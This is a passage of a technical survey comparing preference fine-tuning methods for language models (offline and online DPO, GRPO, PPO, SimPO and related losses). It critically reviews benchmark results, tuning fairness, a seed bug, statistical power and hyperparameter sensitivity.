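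*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), by Tajwar and colleagues, separates two ingredients: sampling from the current model, and a negative gradient, which actively makes bad answers less likely. It treats both as ways to make training "mode-seeking", which means that the model concentrates on some good answers instead of spreading its probability over everything in the data. Standard methods combine the two ingredients differently:

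| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | Offline DPO |
| Fresh answers | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | RLHF, online DPO |

Switching from offline DPO to rejection sampling changes both ingredients at once, adding one and removing the other. This may be one reason their ranking varies so much between studies.

Iterative DPO is an alternative to fully online training that uses fewer resources. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for it on the grounds of coverage and report that it clearly beat offline DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. They kept the original model as the reference in every round, while some other teams use the previous round's model. The choice of reference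 changes what β means. If each round reaches its optimum, a moving reference multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ every round, so three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.033.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the freshness of the answers more finely. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model with DPO. Every $s$ training steps, they updated the copy of the model that generates the answers, so $s=1$ is fully online training. In their offline runs, all the answers came from the starting model, so the data were on-policy at first and then went out of date. They also trained the model with GRPO. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and for general instructions it was a reward model's score.

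The table shows accuracy for the first three tests and win rates or scores from a GPT-4 model for the last two.

| Test | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO | Online minus offline DPO | GRPO minus online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
| NuminaMath | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC23 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | +29.9 | −7.9 |
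| Arena-Hard | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | +12.2 | +3.9 |

Training on fresh answers improved DPO on every test, and by more than the difference between online DPO and GRPO. The AMC23 results are weak evidence because their standard errors are 5 to 7 points. On the two instruction tests, whether online DPO or GRPO does better depends on the benchmark and judge. The last column also includes other differences, since GRPO trains on every sampled answer while DPO trains on one pair per prompt.

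Fully online training was not necessary. DPO scored 58.9% on Math500 with an update every 100 steps, and won 81.6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons with an update every 10 steps. Tang and colleagues likewise found that a little shuffling does no harm. But updating every 100 steps made training on general instructions too unstable, so the safe interval depends on the task. The study used only one starting model, and DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly until the team raised ε in the Adam optimiser.

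Fresh sampling does not always remove DPO's disadvantage. Iterative DPO remained well behind the best version of PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests, and it came last in Xiong, Yao and colleagues' mathematics comparison. Both comparisons also changed other settings, so neither isolates the effect of the loss.

### When a model's own answers are worse data

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on fresh answers sometimes did worse than training on a fixed dataset. They trained several models with two rounds of DPO, using either answers from UltraFeedback or the model's own answers in each round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of answers, so in that respect the comparison is cleaner than Tang and colleagues'. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, after one round from each starting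 point. The last column shows how often the preference model ranked the model's own answers above those in the dataset.

| Starting point | Gain from the dataset | Gain from own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr after a round on the dataset | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

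Zephyr is the most informative case. The fixed dataset was more than twice as effective as Zephyr's own answers in the first round, but Zephyr's answers were four times as effective as the dataset in the second. Researchers who ran only one round would have concluded that on-policy data are worse if they used Zephyr and better if they used Llama 3.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely produces good answers, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can produce good answers, it gains more from comparing high-quality ones. To check this, they trained Zephyr on answers sampled from Llama 3, which were better but less varied than those in the dataset. Training on these answers added 5.4 points in the first round and 8.6 in the second.

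The explanation fits the theory of coverage. Fresh samples help only if some resemble what the optimal model would write, and for a weak model a public dataset may contain more such answers. Sun and colleagues propose using whichever source the preference model favours. Their rule predicted the better source in most cases, including for two more models, but failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. The differences for Phi-2 are small, and they report one figure per setting with no measure of noise, so the evidence comes mainly from Zephyr and Llama.

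### How close DPO is to GRPO

Online DPO and GRPO may perform similarly because they make similar updates. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this for rewards that are either 0 or 1, ignoring GRPO's clipping. Suppose that $m$ of the $K$ answers in a group are correct and $n$ are wrong. GRPO's normalisation gives each correct answer a weight of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. The update is then

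$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers. DPO's update is also a positive weight times the gradient for the better answer minus the gradient for the worse one. Both methods therefore push the same pairs apart.

GRPO's weight depends on how many answers in the group are correct. With eight answers, it is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. DPO's weight shrinks as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

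*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses this difference to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. If two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 form a group by themselves, GRPO gives them weights of 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference falls to about 0.9, and the weight of the 0.6 answer becomes positive. DPO treats the pair the same way whatever other answers are present. The two proofs are compatible because the first establishes only that the methods match except for their weights.

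For right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between the GRPO and DPO losses seems to matter little once both use fresh answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper, "It Takes Two", in which GRPO with only two answers per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. With two answers, GRPO's weights are always 1 and −1 if the rewards differ, so it learns only from which answer is better, as DPO does. Lanchantin and colleagues tried training DPO on every pair of correct and wrong answers in a group, and also tried adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference. There is less evidence for graded rewards, and the instruction tests showed larger differences in both directions.

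### Is online DPO still DPO?

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO, but it needs something to label the new answers, usually a reward model, so it loses the simplicity that made DPO attractive. With a separate reward model, it is no longer a direct preference method, nor is it RLHF in the narrow sense, because it fits pairs instead of maximising a reward directly. Shi and colleagues treat it as a third method and show that it can outperform both DPO and RLHF when the language model and the reward model are limited in the same way.

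The size and even the sign of the gap between GRPO and DPO depend on whether DPO is the offline or online version. In Lanchantin and colleagues' results on Math500, GRPO leads offline DPO by 4.4 points but trails online DPO by 0.6. On AlpacaEval, it leads offline DPO by 22.0 points but trails online DPO by 7.9. Both comparisons are correct, but the offline one is useful to a team deciding whether to build a system for sampling and scoring answers at all, while a team that already has such a system needs the online one. Spangher and colleagues' finding that DPO belongs in the leading group concerns online DPO, so it does not contradict the studies in which offline DPO loses.

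For a multiverse analysis, the clearest solution is to record the loss and the source of the answers as separate choices. The grid will have gaps, because PPO and GRPO rely on samples from the current model, or one very close to it, and have no standard offline version. An analyst can measure the effect of fresh answers within DPO and the effect of the loss among online methods, but not the effect of the loss if every method used a fixed dataset.

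## Studies that tune or train many methods under common conditions

Most of the comparisons so far covered only a few methods and usually tuned some more than others. Three larger studies ran many methods through one pipeline. Spangher and colleagues gave each method a hyperparameter search of the same size. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) searched β and the learning rate for eight direct methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Li ran every method at a single learning rate, without a search.

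| | Spangher and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 17, from all three families | 8 direct methods | 8 in the main comparison, 20 direct methods in another |
| Model size (parameters) | 2 billion | 3 to 14 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Settings per method | 27 for each task and reward | At least six values of β, usually at three or four learning rates | One |
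| Computing | Over 30,000 TPU-hours | About 651 GPU-days | About 235 GPU-hours |

A study can try to compare methods fairly by giving them all the same settings or an equal search over settings. A method is at a disadvantage if the shared settings don't suit it, or if the search leaves out the settings that matter most to it. Both problems occur in these studies.

### An equal search for seventeen methods

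Spangher and colleagues used two tasks, dialogue (HH-RLHF) and summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), and started each from a Gemma model already fine-tuned for that task. A reward model of the same size provided the reward. For summaries, they also ran the methods with a rule-based reward that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of how much the wording overlaps with a human summary.

The team tried each method with learning rates of $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and up to three values of one setting specific to that method. They chose the best runs by reward and ROUGE. A seven-billion-parameter judge then compared these runs' answers to 200 prompts with the starting model's. The table lists the win rates in per cent for eight of the methods.

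| Method | Family | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | RLHF | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | RLHF | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | Direct | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | Direct | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | Rejection sampling | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | RLHF | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | RLHF | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | Direct | 57 | 59 |

The standard error of the difference between two of these win rates is nearly 5 points, so the test can't distinguish between the five methods that scored 68% or more on summaries. These five include at least one from each family.

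In the study by Spangher and colleagues, GRPO and online DPO did well on both tasks. They describe IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently the best, but this is only partly true for dialogue, where IPO barely beat the starting model and best-of-N cloning was 10 points behind GRPO.

PPO trailed DPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue. The third setting in PPO's search was the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 or 2). The search did not vary the batch size, advantage normalisation or the moving reference model, the three changes that took PPO from well behind DPO to well ahead in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. For GRPO, the third setting was the number of answers compared at a time (10, 20 or 50). Both methods had the same number of trials, but PPO's trials probably covered less of what affects its performance.

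The range of learning rates was also too narrow at the lower end. In about two thirds of the entries in the team's table of best settings, the learning rate is $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the grid, so a lower rate might have worked better. It is never $10^{-5}$. The same table lists $5\times10^{-7}$ for at least seven methods, including IPO and best-of-N cloning, although the stated grid doesn't contain that value. The grid also accounts for only about 1,400 of the more than 3,500 runs (27 settings for each of 17 methods on three combinations of task and reward). Some methods may therefore have had a finer search than others.

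The results for DPO's own setting, β, are also puzzling because the best value was 0 in two of the three cases. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 makes the loss constant, so the model learns nothing. β must therefore do something else in this paper, and readers can't use these values in ordinary DPO code.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on control tasks and recommends 25 to 50 trials per method as a practical compromise. The grid of 27 trials is at the low end of that range and contains only three learning rates. The study also found that a search can find good settings well before it gives a stable ranking of methods.

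The paper reports only the best runs, which is its most serious limitation for a multiverse analysis. Readers can't distinguish a method that did well at one of 27 settings from one that did well at 20. All the methods used the same learning rates and penalties, so any two can be compared at nine matched combinations of these settings on each task. Plotting the difference in performance at each combination would have given a small specification curve without extra training.

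The judge adds further uncertainty. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the time, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4 points. GRPO's 75% win rate is above that maximum, which could be due to luck or to the judge's mistakes favouring some methods over others.

### Eight direct losses in one pipeline

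Gorbatovski and colleagues looked only at direct methods trained on fixed preference pairs. Four of their methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) have a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and a version of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO-Zero). The researchers classed these as pointwise because their losses raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately, although Cal-DPO's loss also contains a pairwise term.

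ORPO and ASFT show the difference most clearly because they use the same score. Let $p(y)$ be the answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and let $s(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$ be its log odds. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected answers, the preference terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s_w-s_l]\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

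If β = 1 and the scores are 3 and 1, raising both by 1 leaves the ORPO loss unchanged but increases the ASFT loss from 1.36 to 2.15. ASFT therefore pushes the model to change the overall level of the scores even when their order is already right.

As published, ORPO and ASFT have only one training stage and no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a separate fine-tuning stage and a β to both so that all eight methods could share a pipeline. In a test with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the separate stage raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. (These are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers.) A comparison of DPO with ORPO as published would have shown DPO ahead by 8.6 points, mostly because of the difference in pipeline.

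Adding a tunable β helped ASFT more than ORPO. Compared with leaving β at 1, tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Tuned ASFT was 4 points behind DPO, so untuned ASFT must have been about 47 points behind. On AlpacaEval 2 with the larger model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

The loss formula suggests why. When β is small, a first-order approximation gives

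$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}\approx 2\log 2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(s_w-s_l)$$

When β is small, the ASFT loss depends approximately on only the difference between the two responses' scores, as a pairwise loss does. The best β for ASFT on TL;DR was 0.001, which is small enough for this approximation to hold for typical scores. Tuning β may therefore have helped by making ASFT behave almost like a pairwise method.

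For the main comparison, the team tried at least six values of β for each method and up to four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. The table gives win rates in per cent. The TL;DR column shows win rates against human-written summaries, and the other columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The last column is the average of each method's three best settings.

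| Method | Loss | TL;DR, 3 billion | AlpacaEval, 3 billion | AlpacaEval, 8 billion | Top-three mean, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
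| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

With the smaller model, the methods score nearly the same, apart from ASFT on TL;DR. With the larger one, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. The best runs of the four pairwise methods span only 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO has the highest best run of the four but the lowest average over its three best settings, so ranking these methods by a single best run mostly reflects noise and luck in tuning.

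The team compared the difference between the groups with the differences given by all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. For the larger model, no other division gave a larger difference, so p = 1/70 = 0.014. This one-sided value is the smallest the test can give; a two-sided test would give 0.029. All four measures of answer quality gave the same result, but they are not independent because they assess the same eight models. For the smaller model, p ranged from 0.014 to 0.44.

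The test is valid only if the grouping doesn't depend on the results. Any eight different scores have a top four and a bottom four, so splitting them there after seeing the results always gives a p-value of 0.014. The mathematical form of the losses gives a reason for this grouping, but the team could also have compared other features, such as whether the losses use the reference model. Replication is therefore better evidence than the p-value. The same complete separation appeared with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On mathematics, where the score doesn't depend on a judge, pairwise methods led by about 1.5 points on average with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but the groups overlapped with the 7-billion-parameter version.

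Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the overall level of scores for each prompt. A model has capacity to spare on an easy task and can't use the extra capacity on a very hard one, so the two kinds of loss should differ only on tasks in between. They tested this on a toy problem with small neural networks. Both kinds of loss did equally well when the data contained no differences in level between prompts. When they added such differences, a gap appeared at three hidden units and disappeared above four. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish that the same thing happens in an eight-billion-parameter model.

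This study tuned its methods more equally than most, but still unevenly. SimPO was run at only one learning rate with the eight-billion-parameter model. The Llama runs omitted the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because their results were getting worse as the rate fell. On TL;DR, several pointwise methods were also tested at very small values of β. The best β there ranged from 0.00003 for Cal-DPO to 0.5 for SimPO and ORPO, a factor of about 17,000. Each setting on the instruction tasks was trained only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

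*SimPO*, which introduced the method of the same name, reported thorough tuning of every baseline and a lead of 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best alternative on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives an idea of how much such gaps can shrink by comparing the paper's results for Llama 3 with those of Gorbatovski and colleagues for Llama 3.1. Both studies used eight-billion-parameter base models, the UltraChat dataset for fine-tuning and UltraFeedback for preferences.

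| Method | *SimPO* | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 28.3 |

When another team repeated the comparison with a slightly newer base model, ORPO went from 9.8 points behind SimPO to 0.6 ahead, and IPO went from 7.6 behind to 0.5 ahead. The code and fine-tuning also changed, so these shifts can't be attributed entirely to tuning. Still, SimPO's lead disappeared in the repeat, so it is not a reliable property of the SimPO loss.

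### The same settings at four model sizes

Li instead fixed nearly everything, including the learning rate ($10^{-6}$) and the number of epochs (three). All methods started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models and used training problems from GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent. SGRPO is the version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token.

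| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | **18.4** | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | **34.5** | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | **85.8** |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | **58.0** | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among these methods at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first at 3 billion to last at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict rankings for larger ones.

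The evidence that model size caused the reversal is incomplete. Li used full training up to 3 billion parameters and low-rank training at 7 billion, so size and training method changed together. Li found little difference between the two methods at 3 billion, and argues that low-rank training therefore doesn't explain the reversal. But Li did not run full training at 7 billion, so low-rank training could still have an effect that appears only at that size. The test prompts also varied, with no worked examples for the smallest models and eight for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

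SGRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters applies just as narrowly. At 0.5 billion, SGRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points, and Li had no runs of it at the larger sizes. Two other versions of GRPO did much worse at 1.5 billion. GSPO, which computes its loss for whole answers, reached 39.6% after one epoch, 9.5 points below DPO, and CISPO reached only 5.2% in what was clearly a failed run. If GSPO had represented online reinforcement learning, the study would have reported a lead for DPO about as large as the one it reported for SGRPO.

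### Strict and flexible answer matching

The scores in the table above come from strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the required format. Li also scored most of the models with flexible matching, which looks for a number in the model's output, and under that scoring a different method ranks highest at 7 billion parameters.

| Method, 7 billion | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | **85.8** | 81.0 |
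| DPO | 83.9 | **85.0** |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO scores 2.0 points higher than DPO under strict matching but 4.0 points lower under flexible matching, where it ranks fourth of the five methods. Flexible matching also narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 9.4 points to 4.7, so about half of the apparent difference between the methods at this size comes from how they format answers.

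SimPO scores 4.9 points higher under strict matching than under flexible matching. Li attributes the strict score to unusually reliable formatting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model with perfect formatting would get the same score under both rules. On at least 4.9% of problems, the model gave the right answer in the required format but flexible matching extracted a wrong number, which could happen if the model kept writing after it had answered.

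At 3 billion parameters, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% in the original run but cut the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO's flexible score fell to 42.9% and SimPO's to 40.6%. Fine-tuning and DPO made the model much worse at getting the right number, though both look like improvements under strict matching alone. The apparent jump in ability between 3 and 7 billion parameters is also mostly due to answer format.

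The differences between methods also nearly disappear on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that span 19.3 points on GSM8K are within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems. This gap is smaller than the sampling error of a single score. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models span 0.47 points, and none differs from the starting model by more than 0.3. Training on grade-school problems seems to have changed little besides performance on grade-school problems, so the GSM8K gaps are a poor guide to which method produces a better model overall.

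### The seed bug

Li ran most of the main comparison with several random seeds, but at first the seeds had no effect. The PyTorch component that shuffles the data uses seed 0 unless it is given another, and Li's code did not give it one. Runs with different seeds therefore trained on the same data in the same order and produced identical models. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% three times.

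After correcting the mistake, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order, but some scores changed considerably. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and all three new runs scored below the original. SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual runs from 36.9% to 41.1%. At 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another. Li had no corrected runs at 7 billion, the size at which SimPO takes the lead, so there is in effect only one run per method at that size.

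The bug also affects one of Li's main conclusions, that changing the loss shifts scores by about 1 point while the choice between online and offline training shifts them by about 9. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods with a reference model differed by 1.2 points in the original runs and by 3.2 points in the corrected runs.

### Does any variant beat DPO?

In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 other direct methods, using five seeds per method. None of the other methods was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. Li recommends plain DPO and compares the result with Lucic and colleagues' finding for generative adversarial networks.

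The test had little chance of finding an improvement. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. If another method varies equally, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is

$$2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 1.44$$

Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, so the Bonferroni correction required each to reach p < 0.05/19 = 0.0026. With five runs per method, the observed difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to meet that threshold. The true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of meeting it.

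With a standard deviation of 2.27 and the corrected significance threshold, the design had about 1% power to detect a 1-point difference, not the 80% that Li reports. Reaching 80% power would take about 150 seeds per method for a 1-point difference and about 12 for a 4-point difference.

Some of the differences that were not significant after correction are large compared with those in the rest of the literature. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO (uncorrected p = 0.013), and DPOP, a variant with a different weighting, was 3.9 points above DPO (uncorrected p = 0.019). Either difference could be a real gain or a chance result among 19 comparisons. The experiment rules out very large improvements over DPO at these settings, but it doesn't establish that the methods are equal.

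Even the standard deviation is uncertain. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that the seed bug affected them too. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was at least 0.6 points for every method, and Li doesn't explain how apparently identical training gave different scores. DPO varied much less in the three corrected runs of the main comparison. If that smaller spread is typical, the threshold falls to about 2 points, and ORPO's lead might exceed it.

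SimPO was the only method that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li ran it at β = 0.1, describing the settings as each method's published defaults, but *SimPO* recommends 2.0 to 2.5. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 or 1.5, and in *RePO* (2025), SimPO's results improved steadily as β rose from 1 to 10. In the closest match to Li's experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models and found the best β to be 20, the highest value they tried. These values are 10 to 200 times higher than Li's, so the 11.5-point deficit is weak evidence against SimPO. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO still had the highest strict score with the same low β, which is another reason not to judge a method at one setting.

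### What remains after equal treatment

Once each method has a suitable β and the same fine-tuning stage, most differences among pairwise direct losses are too small to measure with single runs. The ranking can also depend on which team runs the comparison. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO on the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model with the same two datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 2.6 points above DPO in Pan and colleagues' study and 0.9 points below it in Gorbatovski and colleagues'. Both teams tuned β and the learning rate for both methods, but they used different fine-tuning recipes and searched different values.

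Pan and colleagues also report a much larger gap that survived tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates for their four starting points.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 base, 3 billion | 10.5 | 13.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | 36.3 | 33.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 base, 7 billion | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 52.2 | 51.7 | −0.5 |

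They suggest that answer length explains the pattern. The base models trained on UltraFeedback, where the two answers in a pair differ in length by an average of 47% of the longer one. The Instruct models trained on pairs of their own answers, which differ by 22 to 30%, leaving a smaller difference for SimPO to correct. A simpler possibility is that a wider search over DPO's β would have reduced the 9.9-point gap. For both base models, the best β was 0.005, the lowest value searched, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found 0.003 best with the eight-billion-parameter Llama.

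The clearest remaining difference among direct methods is between pairwise and pointwise losses, though only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The difference is consistent across Llama and Mistral on instruction following and smaller on mathematics. It has little practical effect for most teams because DPO is already pairwise.

There is stronger evidence for differences between the families. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, GRPO beat best-of-N cloning by 7 and 10 points on the two tasks. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning more strictly, fixing its hypotheses and success criteria before any training. Both methods trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on an artificial counting task, with the same prompts and automatic checker. GRPO led by 10.9 points on a curated set of prompts. In comparisons added after the first results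 were known, it led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on a mixture, where both methods also had the same number of sampled answers.

Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead over a single round. Part of the lead therefore comes from drawing fresh answers as the model improves, but most of it comes from something else. The evidence covers one task and one model, with three seeds per method. On mathematics, Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO led by only 1 to 4 points when rejection sampling also drew fresh answers throughout training.

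No study in this group tuned all three families on a model larger than 2 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues left out RLHF and rejection sampling. Li left out rejection sampling and ran GRPO only at the two smallest model sizes. It is therefore unknown whether careful tuning shrinks the gaps between families as much as it shrinks the gaps among direct losses.

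## Studies of sensitivity to learning rate, β and data

Nearly every gap reported so far comes from comparing one run of each method, or the best of several. Whether such a gap is large depends partly on how much a single method's score changes when only its settings change. If the difference between DPO at two reasonable learning rates is larger than PPO's lead over DPO, the choice of settings can determine which method scores higher.

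### Peak and typical performance

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined this sensitivity for three direct methods: DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. The researchers trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium on a filtered version of SafeRLHF, then used a separate reward model to score its answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

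At their best settings, DPO had an average reward of 1.6, and SimPO and LN-DPO were within 0.05 of it. SimPO's best model beat DPO's best on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. At the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO's model won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO's. Across the whole grid, SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting checkpoint. DPO did best at low β, but its results also varied most there.

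The method with the highest peak may not be the one that does better at a randomly chosen defensible setting. Suppose five settings of method A give win rates of 60, 52, 50, 48 and 40%, and five settings of method B give 57, 56, 55, 54 and 53% (all invented). A's best setting is 3 points ahead of B's, but at a random setting B is ahead by 5 points on average. A team that tries two of the five settings at random and keeps the better one should still prefer B, which would average 56.0% to A's 54.4%. With three tries, the methods are about level. The peak matters to a lab that can run a long search for every new model and dataset, while the typical score matters to a team that copies its settings from a paper. A peak is also partly luck, as ORPO's single best run in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study suggests.

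Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point because it is less sensitive to its settings, but their grids make that conclusion less secure. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1.0 to 2.5 and its γ from 0.5 to 1.6. A wider range is more likely to include poor settings, so DPO could look more sensitive even if both methods reacted equally to a doubling of β. The team extended each range until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, which is sensible but doesn't make the ranges equally wide. For each learning rate and training length, they also tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings and only five of DPO's, which gave SimPO more chances to reach a high score.

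### DPO on a grid of settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues give the most detailed account of a single method in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, published in October 2026. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 base models on instructions and then trained them with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci, a dataset released with the Olmo 3 models. For each model, they ran the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus between one and nine others, for a total of 70 across the five models. Including runs on Llama models and a second dataset, training and evaluation took 11,849 GPU-hours.

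They scored every model on eleven benchmarks. Four use a judge model to compare chat answers, and the other seven are static tests with fixed scoring rules, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. Because the benchmarks have different scales, the team converted each score to standard deviations from that benchmark's average and then took the mean.

One of the chat benchmarks produces Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win probability of

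$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 DPO settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over its starting checkpoint, which corresponds to a win probability of about 73%. The worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. If the 176-point gain is for the best setting, the worst was 119 points below the checkpoint and would win about a third of comparisons with it.

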